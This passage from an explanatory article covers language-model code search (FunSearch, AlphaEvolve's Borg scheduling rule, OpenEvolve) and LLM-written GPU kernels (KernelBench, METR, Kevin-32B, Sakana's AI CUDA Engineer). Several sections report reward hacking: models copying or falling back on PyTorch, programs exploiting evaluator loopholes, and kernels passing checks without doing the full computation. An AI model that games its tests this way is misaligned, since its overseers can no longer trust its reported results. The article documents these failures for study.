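| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
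| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The OR sets are standard benchmarks. The Weibull sets draw item sizes from a distribution that resembles many real scheduling workloads. FunSearch's heuristics typically put an item in a nearly full bin only if it fits almost exactly. Otherwise they put it in a bin with more room, because a small leftover gap will probably stay empty.

Every FunSearch run on this problem beat the two standard heuristics, first fit and best fit. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate implementation that reached the same 5.30% on OR1. But the standard heuristics are modest baselines because they ignore the distribution of item sizes, whereas FunSearch evolved its heuristics on items like those in the test. Later researchers asked how far the results carry over to other data.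 *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compares five heuristics from language models across a wide range of packing problems. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reviews the follow-up literature and finds no earlier work on why such heuristics do well or whether they are new.

### How AlphaEvolve's loop works

AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to larger programs. Novikov and colleagues describe a loop with these steps:

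1. An engineer puts special comments around the blocks of code that the system may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The rest of the code stays fixed. The starting version has to run, but it can be very crude.
2. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code and scores. The engineer can add instructions or research papers. A language model can also suggest instructions, which evolve in a database of their own ("meta prompts").
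3. A Gemini model proposes edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent program and gives its replacement. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick proposals, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer, better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new program in stages, beginning with small, cheap tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder ones. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines.
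5. The program and its scores go into the database. The database combines islands with an approach called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of many different kinds. A program with an unusual approach can therefore survive even if its score is not among the highest.

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code open to change | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
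| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Samples from language models | Millions | Thousands |
| Choice of model | Small models; larger ones did not help | Stronger models give better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Detailed context and feedback |
| Scores to optimize | One | Several at once |

The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see how much it matters. They used two test problems, neither of which involved scheduling. One was the search for matrix multiplication algorithms, and the other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere at once. On both problems, they tested a version without evolution, in which the language model received the same starting program every time instead of the best programs so far,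 and a version without problem-specific context in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tried removing the meta prompts, using only a small language model, and letting the system change only one function instead of the whole file. Every removal made the results clearly worse, on average over three runs.

### Stranded resources

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centers, assigns each incoming job to a machine. A job needs both processors (CPUs) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its CPUs are free, it can't take another job, and the free CPUs are stranded. The same happens to spare memory on a machine with no free CPUs. Better assignments leave fewer resources stranded, so the same machines can do more work.

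Novikov and colleagues treated this as online bin packing with two sizes instead of one. The bins are machines, each with some free CPU and memory, and every job takes up some of both. AlphaEvolve had to write a function that scores a machine for a given job, starting from the function Borg was using at the time.

Borg first finds the machines that can run the job, and the function only ranks those. Borg then weighs the ranking with other objectives before assigning the job. A bad function could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. This also limits the damage from reward hacking, because a function with an undeserved score could only rank machines that can run the job.

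### The published rule

Let c be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The machine with the highest score, meaning the one closest to zero, ranks first. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it:

| Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
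|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 10 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 6 CPUs, 2 GB |
| 16 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 | 14 CPUs, 56 GB |

The machine with 16 free CPUs ranks first, and the one with 8 ranks last. The job would leave the last machine with 6 free CPUs but only 2 GB of free memory. If later jobs also need 4 GB per CPU, that memory is enough for half a CPU, and the other 5.5 CPUs are stranded.

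The two fractions in the formula penalize this kind of mismatch. Their sum is 2 when the job takes equal shares of CPU and memory, and it grows as the shares move apart. A job that needs a lot of memory therefore tends to go to a machine with a lot of free memory. The first two terms, c + m, favor machines with plenty of room, but they add up to at most 2, so once one share is about 3.7 times the other, the machine ranks below any machine with equal shares, even one that the job would fill completely.

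The preference for roomy machines is the opposite of best fit, which would choose the machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB. Novikov and colleagues do not explain why this preference works better for Google. They describe the rule as tailored to the company's workloads and capacity, so another company might need a different one.

### The evidence for 0.7%

During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of jobs and machines from Google's data centers. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that were not used in the search. It beat the rule in production, and Google introduced it across all its data centers. Later measurements matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that it had been running for over a year. The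 published description of AlphaEvolve involves Gemini 2.0, which Google released in December 2024, so the rule probably came from older models.

At Google's size, 0.7% is a lot of computing. A company with a million identical machines would gain the equivalent of 7,000 more. The baseline was a rule that Google was using in production, and the gain appeared in real data centers as well as in simulation. Few other claims about AI-made efficiency gains have both a production baseline and real-world results.

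But the 0.7% figure covers all of Google's computing, including search, video and email as well as AI. The formula deals only with CPUs and ordinary memory, and Novikov and colleagues do not say how much of the recovered capacity goes to training or running AI models. So the result does not show a 0.7% saving on AI.

No outsider has checked the figure either. Google has not published the simulator, the old rule or the measurements, and Novikov and colleagues do not say how they separated the effect of the rule from other changes. The mix of jobs in a data center is always changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could easily be off by a percentage point, which matters for an effect this small. The figure's agreement with the simulator makes such an error less likely. Novikov and colleagues also do not say how much capacity was stranded to begin with, so it is unclear whether the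 rule removed most of the waste or only a small part of it.

Google had considered a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) for the same job. According to Novikov and colleagues, the AlphaEvolve rule performed better, and engineers could read it, predict what it would do and find faults in it.

### Load balancing with an open version of the loop

Outsiders can't rerun the Borg experiment, but they can use the method. In 2025, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's main ideas. That October, *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) reported on 11 computer systems problems that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had tried to solve with this kind of search, mainly using OpenEvolve. Most of the searches took a few hours and cost less than $20.

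Their largest speedup was on an AI inference problem, balancing work across GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The experts sit on different GPUs, so a GPU with popular experts gets more work than the others. To even this out, the serving software copies the popular experts and decides where to put the copies. It must repeat this whenever demand shifts, so the balancing program should be fast as well as accurate.

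Cheng and colleagues compared three programs in a simulator:

- The Chinese AI company DeepSeek's open-source program goes through the experts from busiest to least busy and gives each to the least loaded GPU with room. It took about 540 milliseconds.
- An unpublished program from a leading AI company, which the researchers do not name, took 19.6 milliseconds. It deals out the sorted experts in a zigzag, from the first GPU to the last and then back again.
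- OpenEvolve's program took 3.7 milliseconds. It also uses the zigzag, which the language models are unlikely to have seen in the company's private code.

That makes OpenEvolve's program about 5x faster than the company's, although a summary table in the same paper gives 2x. All three programs balanced the load equally well, with the average GPU doing 66% as much work as the busiest, so the speedup applies to the balancing step and not to the model's answers. If a system rebalanced once a minute and paused all other work while doing so, cutting the step from 19.6 to 3.7 milliseconds would save less than 0.03% of its time.

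### Scheduling with an open version of the loop

Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, for 60 to 90% less than the normal price but can take them back at any moment. A customer with a deadline must decide when to wait for a cheap machine and when to pay full price. The baseline was Uniform Progress, a policy from an award-winning 2024 paper. It checks whether the job is on schedule and, if not, takes any machine available. This can waste time setting up the job on spot instances that the company takes back soon afterward.

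OpenEvolve's policy tracks how stable the supply of spot instances has been. When there is time to spare, it skips instances that seem likely to disappear. Its cost savings were 7% higher than those of Uniform Progress on average and up to 16.7% higher on individual workloads. The search used a sample of 30% of the recorded workloads. Cheng and colleagues report the final result on the full set, which appears to include that sample, so the test was less strict than Google's.

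The third problem is choosing the order in which a database runs transactions. Transactions that use the same data have to wait for each other, so a good order shortens the total time. The best published method, Shortest Makespan First, looks at a few random transactions at each step and picks the one that adds the least time. OpenEvolve started from a random order and arrived at the same method but found nothing better. Cheng and colleagues think the language models had probably seen the method in their training data.

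The researchers then dropped some constraints so that the program could take longer and rearrange a whole batch of transactions in advance. OpenEvolve's new program tries each transaction in every position and then swaps pairs. Its schedules took 34% less time than those of Shortest Makespan First. Part of that gain must come from the looser constraints, since the older method was built to decide quickly and with less information. The researchers had no published method for the new version of the problem to compare with.

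### Repeated runs and later systems

In October, different students had worked on the different problems with different settings, and the headline results came from the best programs they found. In December, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran three open systems under equal conditions, with 100 rounds per search and three searches per problem. Besides OpenEvolve, they used GEPA, in which a language model writes comments on earlier attempts, and ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's system. These are the average scores on five of the problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5 writing the code:

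| Problem | Human baseline | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region (lower is better) | 101.7 | 112.7 | 99.1 | 107.2 |
| Spot instances, several regions (lower is better) | 92.3 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Balancing experts across GPUs (higher is better) | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Placing models on GPUs (higher is better) | 21.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
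| Ordering transactions in advance (higher is better) | 2,725 | 4,239 | 3,753 | 4,090 |

The average results were weaker than the best ones. ShinkaEvolve produced the fastest balancing program, at 1.51 milliseconds, 13x faster than the AI company's, but its average score on that problem was below the human baseline. On spot instances in a single region, only GEPA beat the published policy on average, and the other two systems' policies were 5 to 11% more expensive. A single run of OpenEvolve on this problem with the default settings would probably have produced a worse policy than the one in the 2024 paper.

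The gains were larger and more consistent where the human baseline was weaker. Nobody had published a policy for spot instances in several regions, so the researchers adapted the single-region policy as a baseline. Placing models on GPUs is an exception, since all three systems beat the baseline, a published method, by about 20%.

Members of the same group published improved search methods in February 2026. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that shifts effort during a run towards whichever lines of search are still improving. It did best on all seven systems problems tested, but with GPT-5 the score on the transactions problem rose only from 4,329 to 4,348. *EvoX* (2026) reports better results with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro than the best human programs on all six problems it covers. One of these is routing data between clouds, where average results in December had been worse than the human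 baseline.

By October 2026, *FrugalEvo* (2026), which describes a search method designed to cost less, had reported scores of 4,405 on transactions and 0.147 on balancing experts. If the scoring has stayed the same, later systems have improved on OpenEvolve's December average on transactions by about 4%. OpenEvolve was already 56% above the human baseline.

Most of these results come from simulators, which leave out much of what happens in a real system. The simulator for balancing experts has 168 lines of code, and in the one for transactions, every operation takes the same time. Cheng and colleagues also found programs that ignored constraints or exploited loopholes in the evaluator. *AIChilles* (2026) presents a tool that looks for hidden weaknesses in programs evolved this way.

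### How much does the evolution contribute?

The three systems scored almost the same on placing models, even though they choose and combine programs in different ways. Perhaps the scores depend mostly on the language model and the evaluator, and little on the evolutionary method.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two much simpler methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favoring those with high scores. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method with rounds on six. The simple methods were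 also competitive on other kinds of tasks, including heuristics for combinatorial optimization, the family of problems that includes bin packing.

How people set up a problem mattered more. On one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt and in one of three without them.

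This seems to contradict AlphaEvolve's ablations, in which removing evolution hurt performance. The kissing number problem, which appears in both studies, suggests that whether evolution helps depends on the problem. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the two simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. A good arrangement is hard to write down in one attempt, so building on earlier attempts helps. But AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget, and Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to evolution.

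In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open evolutionary coding agents on mathematical and competitive programming problems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical constants, using a standard tuning method and 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the final result of the full run. On the programming problems, two of the four systems frequently found changes that raised the score during the search but not on hidden tests.

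The Borg rule can't be the result of tuning constants, because it has none. Its four terms have equal weight, and multiplying the whole formula by a positive number wouldn't change the ranking. But the formula is short enough that a language model might write it in a modest number of independent attempts, or an older genetic search over formulas might find it. Novikov and colleagues mention deep reinforcement learning as the alternative they rejected, and they report no test of these simpler methods on the scheduling problem. The evaluator, a simulator that can draw on years of Google's own workloads, would probably be the hardest part for anyone else to reproduce.

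## Language models start writing GPU kernels, late 2024 to mid-2025

An evaluator for kernels is much easier to build than a simulator of Google's data centers. Anyone with a GPU can run the old and new code on the same inputs and compare the outputs and run times. From November 2024, several groups used such comparisons to test whether language models could write kernels. The models' kernels often ran faster than ordinary PyTorch code, but they did much worse against kernels that specialists had tuned for large AI models.

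### What writing a kernel involves

Suppose a program adds a bias (one fixed number per column) to a matrix and then applies ReLU. The matrix has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns of 32-bit numbers, about 268 megabytes. In eager mode, PyTorch runs two kernels. The first reads the matrix and writes the sums to main memory, and the second reads the sums back and writes the result. These four transfers of 268 megabytes take at least 0.32 milliseconds on an H100. A fused kernel reads the matrix once and writes the result once, which takes 0.16 milliseconds. The fused kernel is twice as fast because memory traffic limits the speed, as it does with ReLU alone.

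Many kernels are written in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of the C++ programming language. The programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the GPU runs them in a huge number of threads, each with its own piece of the data. The core of the fused kernel is short:

```
int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
if (i < n) {
    float t = x[i] + b[i % columns];
    y[i] = t > 0 ? t : 0;
}
```

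The first line computes which number this thread handles, and the second stops threads that would run past the end of the matrix. The sum, t, stays in a register (a small storage location inside the processor) instead of going to main memory.

The speed then depends largely on a few choices, including the block size, which is the number of threads in each group that the GPU assigns to a processor. Small blocks may leave a processor idle while its threads wait for memory, and large ones can use up its registers. Engineers usually find the best size by trial and error.

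Memory layout matters because a GPU fetches memory in pieces of at least 32 bytes, enough for eight 32-bit numbers. Neighboring threads use all the bytes fetched when they read neighboring numbers, but if they read down a column of a matrix stored row by row, each thread may fetch 32 bytes to use four of them.

The last choice is how precisely to store the numbers. Using 16 bits would halve the traffic again and let a matrix multiplication run much faster on the GPU's tensor cores, its special units for matrix arithmetic. However, the answers would be less exact.

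Triton, a language based on Python, leaves more of this to a compiler. The programmer describes what happens to a whole block of numbers at once:

```
i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
inside = i < n
t = tl.load(x + i, mask=inside) + tl.load(b + i % columns, mask=inside)
tl.store(y + i, tl.maximum(t, 0), mask=inside)
```

The programmer still chooses the block size, here called BLOCK, but the compiler divides the work among threads and manages the fast memory. Triton kernels are usually quicker to write than CUDA kernels, but CUDA gives more control over the hardware.

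### KernelBench and fast_p

Most of the experiments used a set of tasks from Stanford University. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, describe 250 tasks, each a piece of PyTorch code that a language model must replace with a faster version. They fall into three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution (an operation common in image models, which slides a small grid of weights over its input).
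- Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse, such as a convolution followed by a bias and ReLU.
- Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures, including the image classifier AlexNet.

The evaluator runs the original and the new code on five random inputs and compares the outputs. If they agree, it runs each version three times to warm up and then times 100 repetitions. To check whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each, and none of the verdicts changed. But every input to a task has the same size, so the test can't catch a kernel that fails at other sizes.

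The benchmark's measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the new code is correct and has a speedup greater than p:

fast_p = (number of tasks that are correct and have speedup > p) / (number of tasks)

Take five invented kernels, one for each of five tasks:

| Kernel | PyTorch time | Kernel time | Speedup | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 ms | 4 ms | 0.5x | Yes |
| B | 6 ms | 5 ms | 1.2x | Yes |
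| C | 8 ms | 5 ms | 1.6x | Yes |
| D | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5x | Yes |
| E | 3 ms | 0.5 ms | 6x | No |

Four of the five kernels are correct, so fast_0 is 80%. Kernel E is the fastest, but it is incorrect and doesn't count toward any score. Of the correct kernels, B, C and D are faster than PyTorch, so fast_1 is 60%. Only C and D exceed 1.5x, so fast_1.5 is 40%, and only one exceeds 2x, so fast_2 is 20%.

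### Single attempts

Ouyang and colleagues first gave each of seven models one attempt per task, with a simple addition kernel as an example, and timed the resulting kernels on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), did best. It beat PyTorch eager on 12% of Level 1 tasks, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3, or 49 of the 250 tasks overall (just under 20%). OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, beat it on 40 tasks, and GPT-4o on 9.

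Most of the kernels failed to compile, crashed or gave wrong answers. Reasoning models crashed less often, but all the models had similar trouble getting the answers right. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the models had too few examples of CUDA to learn from, since it makes up only 0.073% of The Stack, a large collection of public code used for training.

Some of the successes were also largely due to inefficient baseline code. The most striking kernel was 13x faster than PyTorch at multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The original code multiplied by all those zeros, while the new kernel just scaled each row. A programmer could have made the same change in one line of PyTorch.

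DeepSeek-R1's Level 1 score rose from 12% to 38% when the baseline was compiled with torch.compile, because compiled code has a fixed overhead that matters for very short operations. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later resized the tasks in the first two levels to reduce such distortions.

### Many samples with selection

A model that usually fails at a task may occasionally succeed, and an evaluator can pick out the successes. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, succeeded on 4% of Level 2 tasks with one attempt and 37% with the best of 100. More attempts did not help where its chance of success was close to zero. On 34 convolution tasks in Level 1, it never produced a correct kernel in 100 attempts.

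The best-known early result also came from picking the best of many attempts. In November 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *RE-Bench*, which compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. People and agents got the same starting code and hardware, and a program that scored their progress. On a task to speed up a kernel, agents based on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a better solution than any of the nine human experts who tried it.

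*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes what appears to be the same task. The program receives 100 million whole numbers and must compute a running total at every position, including a value only if an odd number of positive values came before it. This is awkward on a GPU, where thousands of threads work at once, because each answer depends on everything earlier in the list. The official solution, written in Triton, makes three passes to find which values count, add them up within blocks, and then add the totals of the earlier blocks to each block.

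Reading 100 million 32-bit numbers and writing the same number of results takes at least about 0.24 milliseconds on an H100. Each extra pass over the list adds to that, so combining passes can save a lot of time.

The result shows that a language model could write an unusually good kernel in 2024, but not that it would do so reliably. Most agent solutions on the seven tasks failed to improve on the reference solution. The agents also submitted solutions at more than ten times the rate people did, which gave them many more chances to find a good one. Nine experts is a small group to compare against, and an expert in machine learning isn't necessarily a specialist in Triton.

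### Repair from error messages and profiles

Human engineers rarely get a kernel right the first time either. They read the error messages, fix the code, and then use a profiler, a tool that shows how long each operation takes. Ouyang and colleagues gave models the same information and allowed ten attempts per task. These are DeepSeek-R1's scores, the share of tasks with a correct kernel faster than PyTorch eager:

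| Information given to the model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Tasks out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 12% | 36% | 2% | 49 |
| Its previous kernel | 18% | 44% | 4% | 64 |
| Also errors and test results | 41% | 62% | 12% | 109 |
| Also the profile | 43% | 72% | 18% | 124 |

Errors and test results account for 45 of the 75 additional tasks, and the profile for only 15. The feedback helped weaker models less. On Level 2, DeepSeek-V3 reached 6% with all three kinds of information, compared with 14% for ten independent attempts.

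After ten rounds, DeepSeek-R1 had a working kernel for over 90% of the tasks in the first two levels, though many of these kernels were slower than PyTorch. Nearly all the remaining failures were kernels that produced wrong answers. Wrong output gives little indication of its cause, whereas a compiler error often identifies the faulty line.

In February 2025, NVIDIA's *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* described a similar loop for attention kernels. Attention comes in many variants, and engineers often need a new kernel for each combination. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a kernel, and a verifier program running on an H100 analyzed it and wrote the next prompt. The loop ran for 15 minutes per kernel. According to NVIDIA, some of the resulting kernels were better than those written by skilled engineers.

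However, NVIDIA's sample prompt helps the model by supplying the exact line of arithmetic for the updated kernel, including a scaling constant. NVIDIA also reports that the loop produced correct kernels for all Level 1 tasks and 96% of Level 2 tasks. These figures measure only correctness, on which Ouyang and colleagues' simpler loop had already exceeded 90%.

### Searches with many branches

A loop that keeps repairing one kernel can get stuck on a poor design. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) instead used a tree search, similar to AlphaEvolve's loop but simpler. Its agent ran eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the agent chose a starting point for the next based on speed, from among the original code and all the attempts so far. It made 300 attempts per task with most models, and could write in PyTorch, Triton or CUDA.

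METR removed 45 KernelBench tasks that were too easy to cheat on or too hard to check. One task calculated the average of numbers that always add up to 1, so the answer never depended on the input. METR then added 14 tasks based on newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

METR's agent achieved an average speedup of 1.81x with OpenAI's o3-mini, and 2.01x when METR took the best kernel from any model. The best kernels from the original KernelBench experiments averaged 1.05x. METR attributes the difference mainly to its better agent and prompts. Its agent also had a larger budget of up to $35, compared with less than $1 per task in the original experiments.

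METR's average is generous. It is a geometric mean that uses the original code's 1x when every attempt fails or is slower than PyTorch. The five invented kernels above would average 1.37x this way. If failures counted as zero and slow kernels at their actual speed, their ordinary average would be 1.16x.

By METR's figures, optimizing a task with o3-mini pays for itself once the code has run for about 27 hours on an H100. A 1.81x speedup cuts 27 hours of work to about 15, so the optimization costs roughly as much as 12 hours of GPU time. Human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, which a small project can't recover, though large AI companies already employ such engineers. METR warns that KernelBench starts from naive PyTorch code, which is much easier to improve than expert-tuned kernels. METR's agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel,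 to new constraints.

In May 2025, Stanford researchers published kernels from another branching search. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* describes how OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first proposed optimizations in plain English. The models then wrote several kernels for each idea, and the fastest ones seeded the next round. These are the published results on an L40S, with PyTorch eager as the baseline:

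| Operation | Precision of the PyTorch code | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 4096 × 4096 | 32-bit | 1.01x |
| Softmax | 32-bit | 1.12x |
| Convolution | 32-bit | 1.80x |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling, fused | 32-bit | 2.90x |
| LayerNorm | 32-bit | 4.84x |
| Matrix multiplication | 16-bit | 0.52x |
| FlashAttention | 16-bit | 0.09x |

Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, and LayerNorm rescales a group of numbers to a standard average and spread. The fused kernel's speedup over torch.compile was lower, at 1.89x.

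According to the published history of the convolution kernel, the first generated version took 7.02 milliseconds, compared with 1.41 for PyTorch. The biggest early improvement came from turning the convolution into a 16-bit matrix multiplication on the tensor cores, which cut the time to 3.46 milliseconds. The researchers intervened once, supplying an idea of their own and a matrix kernel from an earlier search. Nine more rounds of changes, mostly to how the kernel moved and reused data, reduced the time to 0.795 milliseconds.

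The evaluator accepted differences of up to 0.01, so the kernel passed despite its 16-bit arithmetic. The 1.80x speedup is therefore for a kernel that multiplies 16-bit numbers, measured against a 32-bit baseline. When the baseline also used 16 bits, as most large models do, the generated matrix multiplication took nearly twice as long as PyTorch's, and the attention kernel took about 11 times as long. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab acknowledges that 32-bit kernels are often less optimized on recent hardware and so easier to beat.

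The LayerNorm result probably has more to do with the shape of the test data, which had only 16 examples of about 4 million numbers each. Assigning one block of threads to each example suits the many short rows in a language model, but here it would leave most of the GPU idle.

### Reinforcement learning

These methods all leave the model itself unchanged. Kevin-32B, from researchers at Stanford and the software company Cognition AI, was the first model trained to write CUDA kernels by reinforcement learning over several rounds of feedback. The researchers started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and trained it on 180 tasks from the first two levels of KernelBench.

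*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes training in which the model made 16 separate attempts at each task. In each attempt, it wrote four kernels in a row and received feedback after each one. A wrong kernel scored zero, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup. The training then made the model more likely to produce the responses that had earned above-average rewards.

A poor first kernel can lead to a good third one, so each kernel's reward was its own score, plus 0.4 times the score of the next kernel, plus 0.16 times the score of the one after that, and so on. Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct at 0.5x and the third is correct at 2x. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3. The third kernel's reward is 2.3, and the second's is 0.8 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 1.72. The first kernel's reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.69, even though it is wrong.

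Reward hacking appeared early. Smaller models copied the PyTorch code, or wrote a broken kernel that fell back on PyTorch when it failed. Because the models could hardly solve any task without cheating, these tricks were often the only responses with a positive reward, and training reinforced them. QwQ-32B was more capable but still sometimes fused only the easy operations and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's own operations.

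They tested the finished model on 100 tasks it had not seen, with 128 kernels per task, and kept the fastest correct one:

| Model | Tasks with a correct kernel | Average speedup | Tasks faster than PyTorch eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53x | 23% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78x | 21% |
| QwQ-32B, trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85x | 43% |
| Kevin-32B | 82% | 1.10x | 43% |

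This average counts a failed task as zero, so it is much stricter than METR's. Kevin-32B's 1.10x depends on large gains on some tasks, since the model beat PyTorch on fewer than half of all tasks. Compared with training on single attempts, training over several rounds made some of the successful kernels faster but did not raise the number of tasks solved.

The first announcement, *Kevin-32B* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), reported a higher figure of 1.41x, but the model had trained on 180 of the 200 tasks in that average. In the same announcement, Kevin-32B's first LayerNorm kernel ran at 0.6x. A better block size raised this to 4.27x, and further changes to how the threads combined their sums raised it to 9.61x. The Stanford search also had its largest gain on LayerNorm, which is another sign that PyTorch's kernel for this operation was easy to beat at the sizes tested.

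### What the methods cost

The scores come from different tasks, GPUs and averages, so they can't be ranked against each other directly. They do give an idea of what each method cost and what it bought:

| Method | Experiment | Effort per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Ouyang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 kernel | Faster than PyTorch on 49 of 250 tasks |
| Samples with selection | Ouyang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | 100 kernels | From 4% to 37% of Level 2 tasks |
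| Repair with feedback | Ouyang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 10 kernels | Faster than PyTorch on 124 of 250 tasks |
| Branching search | METR, o3-mini | 300 attempts | Average speedup of 1.81x, never counting below 1x |
| Reinforcement learning | Baronio and colleagues, Kevin-32B | 128 kernels, after training | Average speedup of 1.10x, counting failures as zero |

Branching searches can use little compute in total when there are few tasks. The Stanford search used about 7 million tokens (short pieces of text), while Baronio and colleagues put the cost of Sakana AI's evolutionary system at $15 per kernel. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of compute before the model is ready to use. Kevin-32B's training took 40 steps with 512 kernels each, so the researchers had to generate and test about 20,000 kernels. Longer training tended to make the model produce nonsense.

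Baronio and colleagues also compared repair with independent sampling on an equal budget of 128 kernels per task. Kevin-32B averaged 0.65x with 128 independent attempts, 1.02x with 32 lines of four successive attempts and 1.10x with 16 lines of eight. The original QwQ-32B rose from 0.42x to 0.53x when it switched from independent attempts to repair. The trained model did better without feedback than the original did with it, and gained more from feedback. These results are consistent with the Stanford researchers' complaint that repair loops get stuck, because even the best setting followed 16 separate lines of work.

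These scores are now out of date. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a later system unrelated to METR's agent, produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, and its kernels averaged a 1.56x speedup over the default torch.compile on Level 1.

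## The AI CUDA Engineer and its false speedups

On February 20, 2025, six days after METR published its kernel experiments, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that seemed to do far better. The company said it wrote kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Within about a day, outside users had shown that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than PyTorch. The kernel had passed the correctness test without doing the full computation.

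### How the system worked

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages, which they applied to the 250 KernelBench tasks:

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes the weights as explicit inputs. This makes the translation easier.
2. A language model translates the function into CUDA, and the evaluator compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's. If the kernel fails, another call to a model summarizes the error, and the translator tries again, up to ten times.
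3. An evolutionary search looks for faster versions. It runs for ten rounds of four kernels each. The prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the test, ordered from slowest to fastest, with profiling data and a general hint, such as changing the block size. Some prompts also ask a model to combine the best features of several earlier kernels.
4. The system keeps the finished kernels in an archive. When it starts on a new operation, it looks up kernels for similar operations and adds them to the prompt as examples.

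The search used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second stage produced kernels that passed the test for 229 of the 250 tasks. The researchers then used the archive on 15 tasks that had failed, and six of those tasks succeeded. Three of the six resulting kernels were as fast as PyTorch, and the other three were 30 to 100 times slower.

Sakana released the archive as a dataset of about 30,600 kernels and suggested that others train models on it. The dataset labels 17,481 of them as correct, but those labels came from the evaluator that later proved faulty.

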